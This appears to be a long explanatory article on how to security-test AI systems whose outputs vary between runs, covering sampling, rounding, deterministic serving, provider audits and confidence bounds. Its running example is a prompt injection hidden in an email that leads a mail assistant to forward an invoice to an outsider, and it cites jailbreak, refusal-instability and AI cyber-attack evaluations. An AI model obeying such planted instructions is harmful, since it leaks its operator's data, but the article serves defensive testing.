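# Security Validation and Standards for Non-Deterministic AI Systems

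## What non-determinism means and what security testing has assumed

Security validation checks whether a system will withstand the attackers it meets in use, mostly by having testers attack it first. Its methods developed around software that does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but many AI systems can respond differently to the same input.

Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads incoming mail and writes summaries for its staff. A tester sends it a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The assistant summarises the message and does not forward the invoice. The tester repeats the test with the same message, model and settings, and gets the same result nine times. On the tenth try, the assistant forwards the invoice. Patrick Sullivan, chief technology officer of the security company Akamai, said on a podcast by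 FS-ISAC, the body through which financial firms share news of threats, that a payload that does nothing once may work the next time someone sends it to the same application.

The name for this is non-determinism: the same input to the same system can produce different outputs, as seen by the person using or testing it. "The same system" here means the same configuration, which is everything that fixes the thing under test: model version, settings, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, permissions, guardrails and serving software. One execution of one test case on one configuration is a run. The rate of one in ten is invented for the example, but low rates are realistic. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in web content, the instructions in their original wording succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on which of seven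 agents received them. (Those are shares of 1,024 different tasks, so they give no retry rate for any single instruction.)

### How a model writes, and how an attacker gets in

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, including its own output. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens by making each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T). At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token.

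Suppose the response to the invoice depends on one token, with a probability of 0.9 that the model continues the summary and 0.1 that it starts a "forward" command. At temperature 1, the command appears in one run in ten. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which gives 0.01/0.82, or about one run in 82. At temperature 0, the command never appears in theory, but the arithmetic of the serving hardware can still make outputs differ in practice. Real outputs seldom depend on one token, and small chances of variation add up over a long text. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at each of 100 steps, the software picks it every time in only 37% of runs.

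Testing at temperature 0 measures a setting that users may never run. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats a deterministic decoder as a useful control that suppresses the variation found under common settings. Its experiment sent each of 50 harmful requests to an older open model 100 times at temperature 0.8, the documented default of Ollama, a program for running models locally.

The mail assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps. The hidden line is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them instead of its user or operator. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that attackers exploit the lack of separation between the developer's trusted instructions and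 outside data, which current agents generally combine into a single input. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the person typing it.

Developers defend against both with guardrails, which are rules, filters or trained refusals that keep a system within its policy. A filter can be ordinary code, but a trained refusal is made of tokens that the software samples in the same way as any other output.

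Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how that affects refusals. He put 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) at four temperatures, with five random seeds each; a seed is the number that starts the random draw. A second model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across all temperatures and seeds. With the temperature held at 1.0 and only the seed varying, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%, and at temperature 0 it was still 4.9% to 12.0%. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the labelling model's own inconsistency, which alone accounts for at least 9 of one model's 81 label changes. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for the few requests about self-harm, so the figures do not measure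 the chance that a model gives a dangerous answer. They do establish that one answer per request is a poor record of what a model refuses, although they provide little evidence about the largest current models.

### Four assumptions

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, for example whether the mail filter strips hidden text as designed. Validation checks whether the system serves its purpose, which for the assistant means keeping invoices inside the company while real attackers write to it. A system can pass verification and fail validation if its specification omits an attack that matters. In certification, an independent body states in writing that a product meets a published requirement. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that it does.

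Conventional security work assumes that the tester knows the correct result in advance, that a failure, once found, will repeat, that rerunning the test confirms a fix, and that a certificate stays true as long as the version doesn't change. Hussein Bahmad, who manages penetration testers (people companies pay to break into their systems), gives an overlapping list in NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*: outputs are definable, behaviour is deterministic, the logic sits in the source code, and security boundaries are explicit.

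His example of a known correct result is a discount function that should return 10 when given 100. The request "summarize internal meeting notes" has no single correct result, since three bullet points and two paragraphs may both be right. Testers call whatever decides between pass and fail the test oracle, and a summary has no obvious one. Security tests lack an oracle less often than this example suggests. The mail log shows whether the invoice left the company, and CAISI likewise counts an agent as hijacked when it completes the attacker's task. Pass and fail are harder to decide when the harm lies in the text itself, as with a partial answer surrounded by warnings. In such cases testers often rely on a grader, a program that judges outputs and makes mistakes of its own.

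Routine security work depends on repeatability more than people usually acknowledge. A penetration tester's report lists the steps that reproduce a flaw, and a developer follows them to see the failure before looking for its cause. With the mail assistant, a developer who follows the steps sees a correct summary nine times in ten, and many teams would then close the ticket without fixing the flaw.

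For the same reason, one passing test doesn't show that a fix worked. Suppose the developer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions in mail, then reruns the test once and it passes. Even if the new sentence had no effect, the test would have passed with 90% probability.

Certifiers in other fields have long worked with probabilities, so a certificate can include one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews practice in safety-critical engineering and cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It also reports that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. The mail assistant has no such repeatable component, whose behaviour an assessor could establish once and then rely on. No version of the assistant resisted the injection every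 time. The assistant followed it in about one run in ten, and a tester can only learn that rate by running the test many times.

### What non-determinism is not

With its temperature set to 0 and perfectly repeatable arithmetic, the assistant would be fully deterministic but could still be insecure and hard to predict. Suppose the tester tries an injection with different wording, which gives the "forward" command a probability of 0.6 at the deciding token. This attack would work in six runs out of ten at temperature 1, but it works every time at temperature 0. If the tester then changes the greeting from "Dear all" to "Hi all", the probability drops to 0.45 and the attack never works. Both results repeat perfectly, but nobody could have told beforehand which greeting was safe.

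The problem with the greeting is sensitivity to wording, which Rabanser and colleagues distinguish from inconsistency. They measure consistency by comparing repeated runs under identical conditions, while one of their measures of robustness compares performance across rephrasings such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. If p is instead the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds, an assistant that always forwards the invoice scores 1, the same as one that never does, while one that forwards it in one run in ten scores 0.64. Consistency is worth measuring, but it does not measure security, and Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their scope.

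Opacity is also distinct from randomness. No one can tell from a model's billions of parameters why the greeting mattered, and that would be true even if the model had no randomness. A die, by contrast, is well understood but still random. Change over time is a difference between two configurations. When a provider updates the model behind the assistant, yesterday's results describe a different system, even if both versions are fully repeatable.

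The technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems*, defines a deterministic system as one that always produces the same outputs and final state from a given set of inputs and starting state. It has separate entries for drift, explainability and adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong answer).

Later material blurs these distinctions. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) sets examinations for professional testers, and its *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) lists "slight variations in input values" under non-determinism. The syllabus also describes "locked" systems, whose behaviour stays fixed after deployment, as largely deterministic, though it notes that the behaviour of large networks can vary with the hardware. But a chatbot with frozen parameters, which ISTQB counts as locked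 between updates, normally uses random sampling to produce each answer.

Confusing non-determinism with sensitivity to wording or with the effects of an update can lead testers to choose the wrong test. Repeated runs reveal non-determinism, new wordings reveal sensitivity, and an update requires a new round of tests. Bahmad begins his argument for a new kind of testing with a chatbot that revealed its secret instructions two days after launch, in response to a prompt variation that the team's automated suite had never contained. As he describes it, the suite lacked the necessary input, so running it a thousand more times would not have exposed the problem.

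### Ordinary software varies too

An experienced tester may object that none of this is new. The result of a multithreaded program can depend on which thread finishes first. Large projects have flaky tests, which pass and fail on unchanged code. Many algorithms use random numbers deliberately. Computer Things, a newsletter on software specification, calls this one of the most common kinds of non-determinism and notes that a fixed seed makes it repeatable. Theorists also use the word in a different sense. In lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin, a non-deterministic algorithm has a set of possible actions at each step, with no probabilities attached, and the usual question is whether it can succeed at all, which is roughly what matters to an attacker with unlimited tries.

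The objection is largely right and can be taken further, because variation in ordinary software sometimes determines a security outcome. A program may check that a user is allowed to open a file and then open it a moment later, and an attacker who swaps the file in between will succeed on some attempts. But a programmer can find and fix the two lines at fault, and everyone agrees on what the program should have done. Cryptographic software is a harder comparison, because it uses a randomised test to decide whether a number is prime. One round of the common Miller–Rabin test wrongly passes any given composite number with probability at most 1/4, and forty independent rounds reduce that to below one in 10^24. This randomness is accepted in a security decision because "prime" has an exact definition and a proof bounds the error.

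The mail assistant has neither of these advantages. Whether it forwards the invoice is itself random, and there is no separate check to repair. Nobody can derive the 0.1 probability from theory, and the attacker chooses the input that sets it. Most of what the assistant writes also has no specification of the right output. However, Bahmad points out that authentication, rate limiting and input validation in the ordinary code around the model remain deterministic, and conventional tests still work on them.

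### The standards document that named the problem

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 was published in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It states that AI-based systems "can be non-deterministic" and that the main challenge in testing them is the test oracle problem, which means that testers struggle to determine the expected result and therefore whether a test has passed. The report then describes techniques that don't require a known answer. One is back-to-back testing, in which a second version of the system supplies the expected results. Another is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect and checks for that effect.

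The ISO/IEC technical report offers guidance and information rather than requirements, and it gives little guidance where security testers would now want it. The clause on probabilistic and non-deterministic systems shares a single page with several others, and no heading in the table of contents concerns the number of test runs. The report defines adversarial testing as trying out adversarial examples, which suits an image classifier fooled by a few altered pixels. The definition does not cover an injected sentence in plain English, because that is not a small alteration of a working input.

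The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, judged the document superficial and told auditors not to ask for it. It also disputed the central claim. It argued that a manufacturer who told a regulator's assessors that the correct output was unknown would not persuade them, since someone has to specify for every test scan whether the software should find a tumour. This objection is fair for classifiers, but it does not apply to systems that write free text or choose their own sequence of actions, which have since made the oracle problem pressing.

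ISTQB still cites the 2020 report TR 29119-11 as detailed guidance, alongside ISO/IEC 42119, a newer series in development. ISO/IEC closed its latest review of TR 29119-11 on 5 March 2026, and the first edition remains the published version.

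## Sources of varying output, and which can be removed

To measure how often the mail assistant forwards the invoice, a tester first lists what can change between two runs that look identical. Developers deliberately have the model draw each token at random. Rounding in the server's arithmetic adds unintended variation, and a provider may change the model without notice. An agent also reads mail, web pages and the date while it works, and these can differ between runs. The tester can remove some of this variation without slowing the system and some only by slowing it, but has little control over a model that another company runs.

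### The random draw

The temperature rule from the mail example is called softmax. Written out in full, it gives a token i with score sᵢ the probability

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the assistant has only three candidates for its next token: "The" with a score of 4, "Also" with 3, and "forward", which starts the command, with 1. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7. They add up to 77.4, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 every score counts double, and the probabilities become 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The command appears in about one run in 28 at temperature 1 and one in 460 at temperature 0.5.

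Many serving programs also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. A setting called top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, "The" and "Also" together reach about 96%, so the software would never draw "forward", even though the model is the same. A test record without the top-p value can therefore omit the setting that decided the result.

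*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how most current serving programs draw each token. The program adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed fixes the noise, so the same seed and the same scores always give the same token. SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, accepts a seed with each request. Its deterministic mode uses seed 42 by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*.

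Fixing the seed removes random variation by repeating the same draw on every run. In the example, about 3.5% of seeds produce the command at temperature 1, and a tester who always uses seed 42 learns only whether that seed does.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the noise drops out, but most servers still give varying output, because of rounding.

Computers hold the scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. If a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a script that added the same eight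 numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. Models commonly run in BF16, a format that holds between two and three significant decimal digits.

Rounding would still repeat exactly if the additions always came in the same order. A popular explanation was that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable moments and add their results as they arrive. The software developer Simon Willison had believed this too, as Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, his blog note on the work, acknowledged. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result matched to the last bit. The order of additions stays the same while the amount of work stays the same. On a live server the amount of work changes all the time, with the following effect:

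1. The server processes requests from several users together, as a batch, because that uses the GPU efficiently. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
2. Every layer of the model needs long sums. With a large batch, the kernel (the GPU program for one operation) gives each sum to a single core. With a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals.
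3. A split sum has a different order of additions, so it rounds differently and the token scores shift slightly.
4. If the two highest scores are nearly tied, the shift can reverse them, and the software picks a different token.
5. The model computes all later tokens from a text that now contains the different one, and the two outputs drift apart.

Ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result can depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. The server as a whole may still be deterministic, since the same set of requests would give the same set of outputs. But the tester sends only one of those requests, so the effect of the others looks like noise.

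Later work has shown that this account is incomplete. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the serving program also chooses between kernels according to batch size, and that two kernels that are each unaffected by the batch can still round the same sum differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks are chosen. Output can also vary when a request runs alone. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt repeatedly at batch size 1 on an Nvidia H100 and got more than one text. At step 280, a score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two competing tokens. The variation stopped when they disabled the default attention component. Batch size is probably the main cause on busy servers, but a tester can't assume that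 an idle machine gives repeatable output.

### Eighty texts from one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits account for the rest of the 80 versions. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

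The experiment covers one prompt and one model, so testers cannot apply its figure of 80 to other systems. The first split was not an error, because Queens is part of New York City. A similar near-tie could occur when the mail assistant chooses between continuing its summary and starting a command, and the amount of server traffic would then determine whether the attack worked.

### How often the result changes

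Variation in output matters to a security tester only if it changes a decision. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that it can. Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it did not write identical text in all ten runs for any question. Longer outputs varied more. Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because the models ran on other companies' servers. However, when they ran a small Llama model on their own GPUs without speed optimisations, its output was identical every time. That fits the explanation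 Thinking Machines Lab gave a year later.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on hardware they controlled. They used 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, or about three of the 30 problems. In FP32, a format that stores 23 binary digits of fraction where BF16 stores 7, the standard deviation was zero.

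On the larger MATH500 set, the same model in BF16 produced texts that diverged somewhere between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.04 points. FP32 reduced the share of diverging problems to 2.2%. Yuan and colleagues traced the divergence to near-ties between the leading tokens, which in one example had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

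Effects on shorter tasks are smaller. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, and the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required calling a software function, and two of the calls changed with the composition of the batch. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that about 1% to 7% of texts differed at temperature 0, but a grader model rated more than 99% of outputs as equivalent.

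None of these experiments involved an attacker. The closest security evidence is Larsen's study of refusals, in which some labels changed even at temperature 0. For an assistant that runs at temperature 1 and forwards the invoice in one run in ten, rounding adds little to the variation from random sampling. Rounding matters more to a tester who runs each attack once at temperature 0 and assumes the result won't change.

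Averaging over repeated samples also reduces the effect of rounding noise. Yuan and colleagues compared the DeepSeek model's average accuracy across six set-ups in BF16 at temperature 0.7. The standard deviation across set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem to 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 no longer had an advantage over BF16 for that model on that test.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

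Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of additions the same at every batch size. In the attention step, for example, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free. The version from Thinking Machines Lab always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232. The GPU runs slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the load.

In the lab's timing test, one GPU answered 1,000 requests to the model Qwen3-8B, with outputs of 90 to 110 tokens. The serving program vLLM took 26 seconds with its default settings and 55 seconds in an unoptimised deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the default. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic inference slowed SGLang by an average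 of 34.35% with its two faster attention components, also using an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

Measurements from 2026 are less favourable. Xin and colleagues served two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on four GPUs with simulated user traffic. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. LMSYS had timed fixed groups of 256 requests, which may explain much of the difference. Xin and colleagues were also comparing these modes with their own faster method, so an independent timing would be useful.

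Support has since widened. An earlier version of the vLLM documentation limited the feature to Nvidia's H and B series. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now also lists older Nvidia chips, AMD Instinct GPUs and Intel processors, along with tested models up to the size of DeepSeek-V3. It still describes the feature as a beta, and some unusual layer sizes remain unsupported when a model runs across several GPUs. SGLang covers six attention components, some with restrictions, and can repeat sampled output above temperature 0 if the request includes a seed.

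A tester should check for batch invariance before relying on it. Yang, In and Zhang (*Batch-invariance*, 2025) tried vLLM's first implementation, and none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. A 2026 blog post by the developer monishver11, *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, describes an equality test that failed intermittently on Nvidia L4 GPUs with batch invariance switched on, though it passed on other hardware. SGLang includes a check that sends the same prompts under varying conditions and counts the distinct outputs, of which there should be only one.

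Several newer designs try to make repeatability cheaper:

- Detent, the method of Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but fixes the choice between them in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as standard serving, after tuning for the expected traffic.
- BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, pads each batch to a fixed shape, so a protected request always meets the same arithmetic. The faster of its two versions adds less than 1% to the latency of ordinary batching in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, and vLLM's mode takes more than twice as long. Its guarantee holds only for one batch size and layout.
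- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly first and verifies it afterwards, and slows down only those requests that need a repeatable answer. A company could use it for test and audit traffic and leave its customers' requests alone.

Higher precision can also reduce variation in output. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged across their set-ups. Batch-invariant kernels give identical outputs, but only on the same hardware and software. LayerCast allows a few divergences but works across different GPUs, so it suits two laboratories that want to compare results.

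### Updates, tools and the clock

No kernel can keep outputs the same if the provider replaces the model. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. More recent cases involve the serving software. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the software from drawing the most likely tokens, so answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. They also note that when some companies served the open model Kimi K2, its tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. Each of these changes creates a new configuration, even when the model's name stays the same.

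An agent adds sources of variation outside the model. Suppose the mail assistant can search the company's documents, check a calendar and see today's date. On Tuesday the search returns a file that did not exist on Monday, and the invoice in the test message is now overdue. The model has received a different input, but the tester, who sent the same message both times, sees only that the result has changed. Testers can remove this variation by recording the tools' responses, keeping a copy of the document store and setting a fixed date. This works until the agent makes a call that is not in the recording, because there is then no response to return.

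Small differences also add up over many steps. If each tool call had an independent 1% chance of changing, a task with 20 calls would take a different course in about 18% of runs. The 1% figure is close to the two in 188 that Qi and colleagues observed, although their requests were single calls. Some of this variation needs no remedy. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) separates technical non-determinism in the model from non-deterministic behaviour of the surrounding process, and argues that the first is tolerable if it doesn't reach the process's authoritative records. For example, a summary can be worded differently in each run without harm, but sending an invoice to a different recipient would be harmful.

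### What a tester gains from repeatability

With all of these sources under control, a developer can exactly replay a failure, or a vulnerability reported by someone else, and change one thing at a time to find its cause. An auditor can rerun a logged decision and confirm that the system produced it. Both need a complete record of the configuration, the seed and everything the tools returned. vLLM's documentation also lists debugging, testing and validation as uses of reproducible output.

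Repeatability is much less useful for estimating risk. If the company also fixes the seed in production, the same message always gets the same response, but an attacker whose injection fails can still change the greeting and try again. The tester has learned only what one wording does with one seed on one type of GPU. Under another seed the assistant may forward the invoice, and anyone certifying a version would have to state which of these details the certificate covers. A deterministic mode can even mislead a tester, because 100 identical passes look like strong evidence but provide no more information than a single run.

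Who can control what depends largely on who runs the model:

| What varies | What keeps it fixed | Can the customer of a hosted model do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Temperature 0 or a seed | Only where the provider offers these settings |
| Order of additions | Batch-invariant serving | No, the provider decides |
| GPU type and serving software | The same machines and versions | No |
| Model version | A stored copy of the weights | Only while the provider keeps a dated version available |
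| Tools, documents and clock | Recorded responses and a fixed date | Yes, in a test environment the customer runs |

### Checking which model the provider ran

A customer who can't control the server may still be able to check whether it runs the advertised model. Running that model on the same prompt and comparing the texts is unreliable, because rounding can make the outputs differ even when both models are the same. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method that tolerates these differences.

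The verifier needs the model's weights, the provider's output and the seed. It runs the prompt and output through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the text again. At each position, it adds noise from the seed to the model's value for each candidate token and finds the token with the highest total. The position scores zero if the provider picked the same token. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals. For example, totals of 5.20 for the verifier's token and 5.15 for the provider's give a score of 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold from runs it knows to be honest. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, so a provider has little room to deviate unnoticed.

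Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with deliberate faults. A common fault is quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save money. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a fault-free one. For 4-bit quantisation, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. With false alarms limited to 1%, the corresponding figure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000.

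Smaller faults were harder to detect. When the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types, the standard score could not be used to reliably distinguish temperature 1.1 from 1.0 on that model, even with 10,000 tokens. In the three-token example, that increase in temperature raises the probability of "forward" from 3.5% to 4.5%. The difference became detectable again when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

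A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal values and detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. It works without a shared seed, but the provider has to save and send the records. The records also do not show whether the software sampled the tokens correctly.

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B by sending each one 2,000 prompts at temperature 0, which requires no seed. Groq's output was close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Karvonen and colleagues therefore interpret the scores as evidence of a different specification and don't claim that quality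 was poor. Even so, a security result from one service may not hold on another with a different system prompt.

A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by running the correct model only for requests at temperature 0. Outsiders also can't use the method on models whose weights are secret, which include the main commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only the provider can use it on these, on its own traffic. Outsiders could instead use a statistical test by Gao and colleagues, which compares two collections of outputs and needs no access to the model. The tester of the mail assistant could save a large sample of outputs on the day she tests it and compare it with a new sample a month later. A clear difference would show that something in the configuration had changed, but not what, and the comparison could miss a small change.

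## How many runs a security claim needs

Suppose a tester has recorded everything that can vary, then sends one injection to the mail assistant 100 times, with a new seed each time, and no invoice leaves the company. Her manager wants to tell customers that the assistant resists this attack. No test can confirm that claim as worded, because it doesn't include a failure rate and the 101st run may go differently.

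### From a sentence to a claim

The tester can work with the sentence once she has settled five things:

- the configuration, recorded in full
- the set of attacks, including where they came from and how much effort the attacker may spend in each run
- what counts as a failure, for example that the mail log shows any part of an invoice going to an outside address
- the highest failure rate the company will accept
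- the confidence level, usually 95%

Testers can then claim with 95% confidence that an attack picked at random from this set sends out an invoice in fewer than 1% of runs on this configuration.

The 95% means that if many testers used this method to compute a limit, each for a different system, at least 95% of the limits would hold. It is not the probability that this assistant fails in fewer than 1% of runs. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

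The acceptable rate should depend on how often the system is attacked. If the company receives 2,000 hostile messages a year that resemble the test set, a rate of 1% means about 20 leaked invoices a year. To expect no more than one leak in ten years, the company needs a rate of one in 20,000 or lower. Even that rate is too high if an attacker can keep resending a message until it works.

### When every run is clean

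Let p be the probability that the attack succeeds in one run. If the runs are independent and p is the same in each, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester doesn't know p, but she can rule out values that would have made her clean series very unlikely. At 95% confidence, she rules out every p for which the series had less than a 5% chance. The largest value she can't rule out satisfies

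(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives an approximation simple enough for mental arithmetic. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
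| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

After her 100 clean runs, the tester can therefore claim a rate below about 3%. She would need 299 clean runs to claim a rate below 1%, and about 60,000 to claim one below one in 20,000. The original flaw, which leaked the invoice in one run in ten, was easier to find because 29 runs would miss it less than 5% of the time.

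These figures hold only if the test oracle makes no mistakes and the runs are independent. Repeated runs with a fixed seed on a deterministic server are not independent.

If one run in 300 leaks the invoice, the highest leak rate consistent with the results rises from about 1% to about 1.6%. A company that wants to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 1% must plan 473 runs, or 628 to allow for two. It must decide how many failures to allow before testing starts, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a clean series. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a series of 299 runs has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of ten such series is clean is about 40%.

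The same objection applies to a team that watches the results and stops when they look good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers a tool called optstop that keeps running test cases where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to save money, but the formula above assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance. Anyone who stops early therefore needs a method that accounts for the stopping rule.

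A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of what the claim allows, would complete 299 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. The test would reject nearly half of such assistants, giving their makers a strong incentive to repeat it without reporting the first attempt.

### When some attacks succeed

When a test produces both successes and failures, the tester needs a confidence interval with a lower and an upper bound. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper by Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, sets out the usual method for language models. The interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate, which assumes that an average over many questions follows a bell curve. That assumption fails when runs are few or failures are rare. With no failures in 100 runs, the standard error is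 zero, so the method puts the failure rate at exactly 0%.

The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%.

The result of 3 in 10 comes from a real test. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (a saved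 version of the same model), and 3 of 10 on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Here the AI system is the attacker and the network is the target, but the same statistics apply as for the mail assistant.

In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports. Exact 95% intervals for these results are wide:

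| Model | Range | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 71.5% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 73.5% to 100% |

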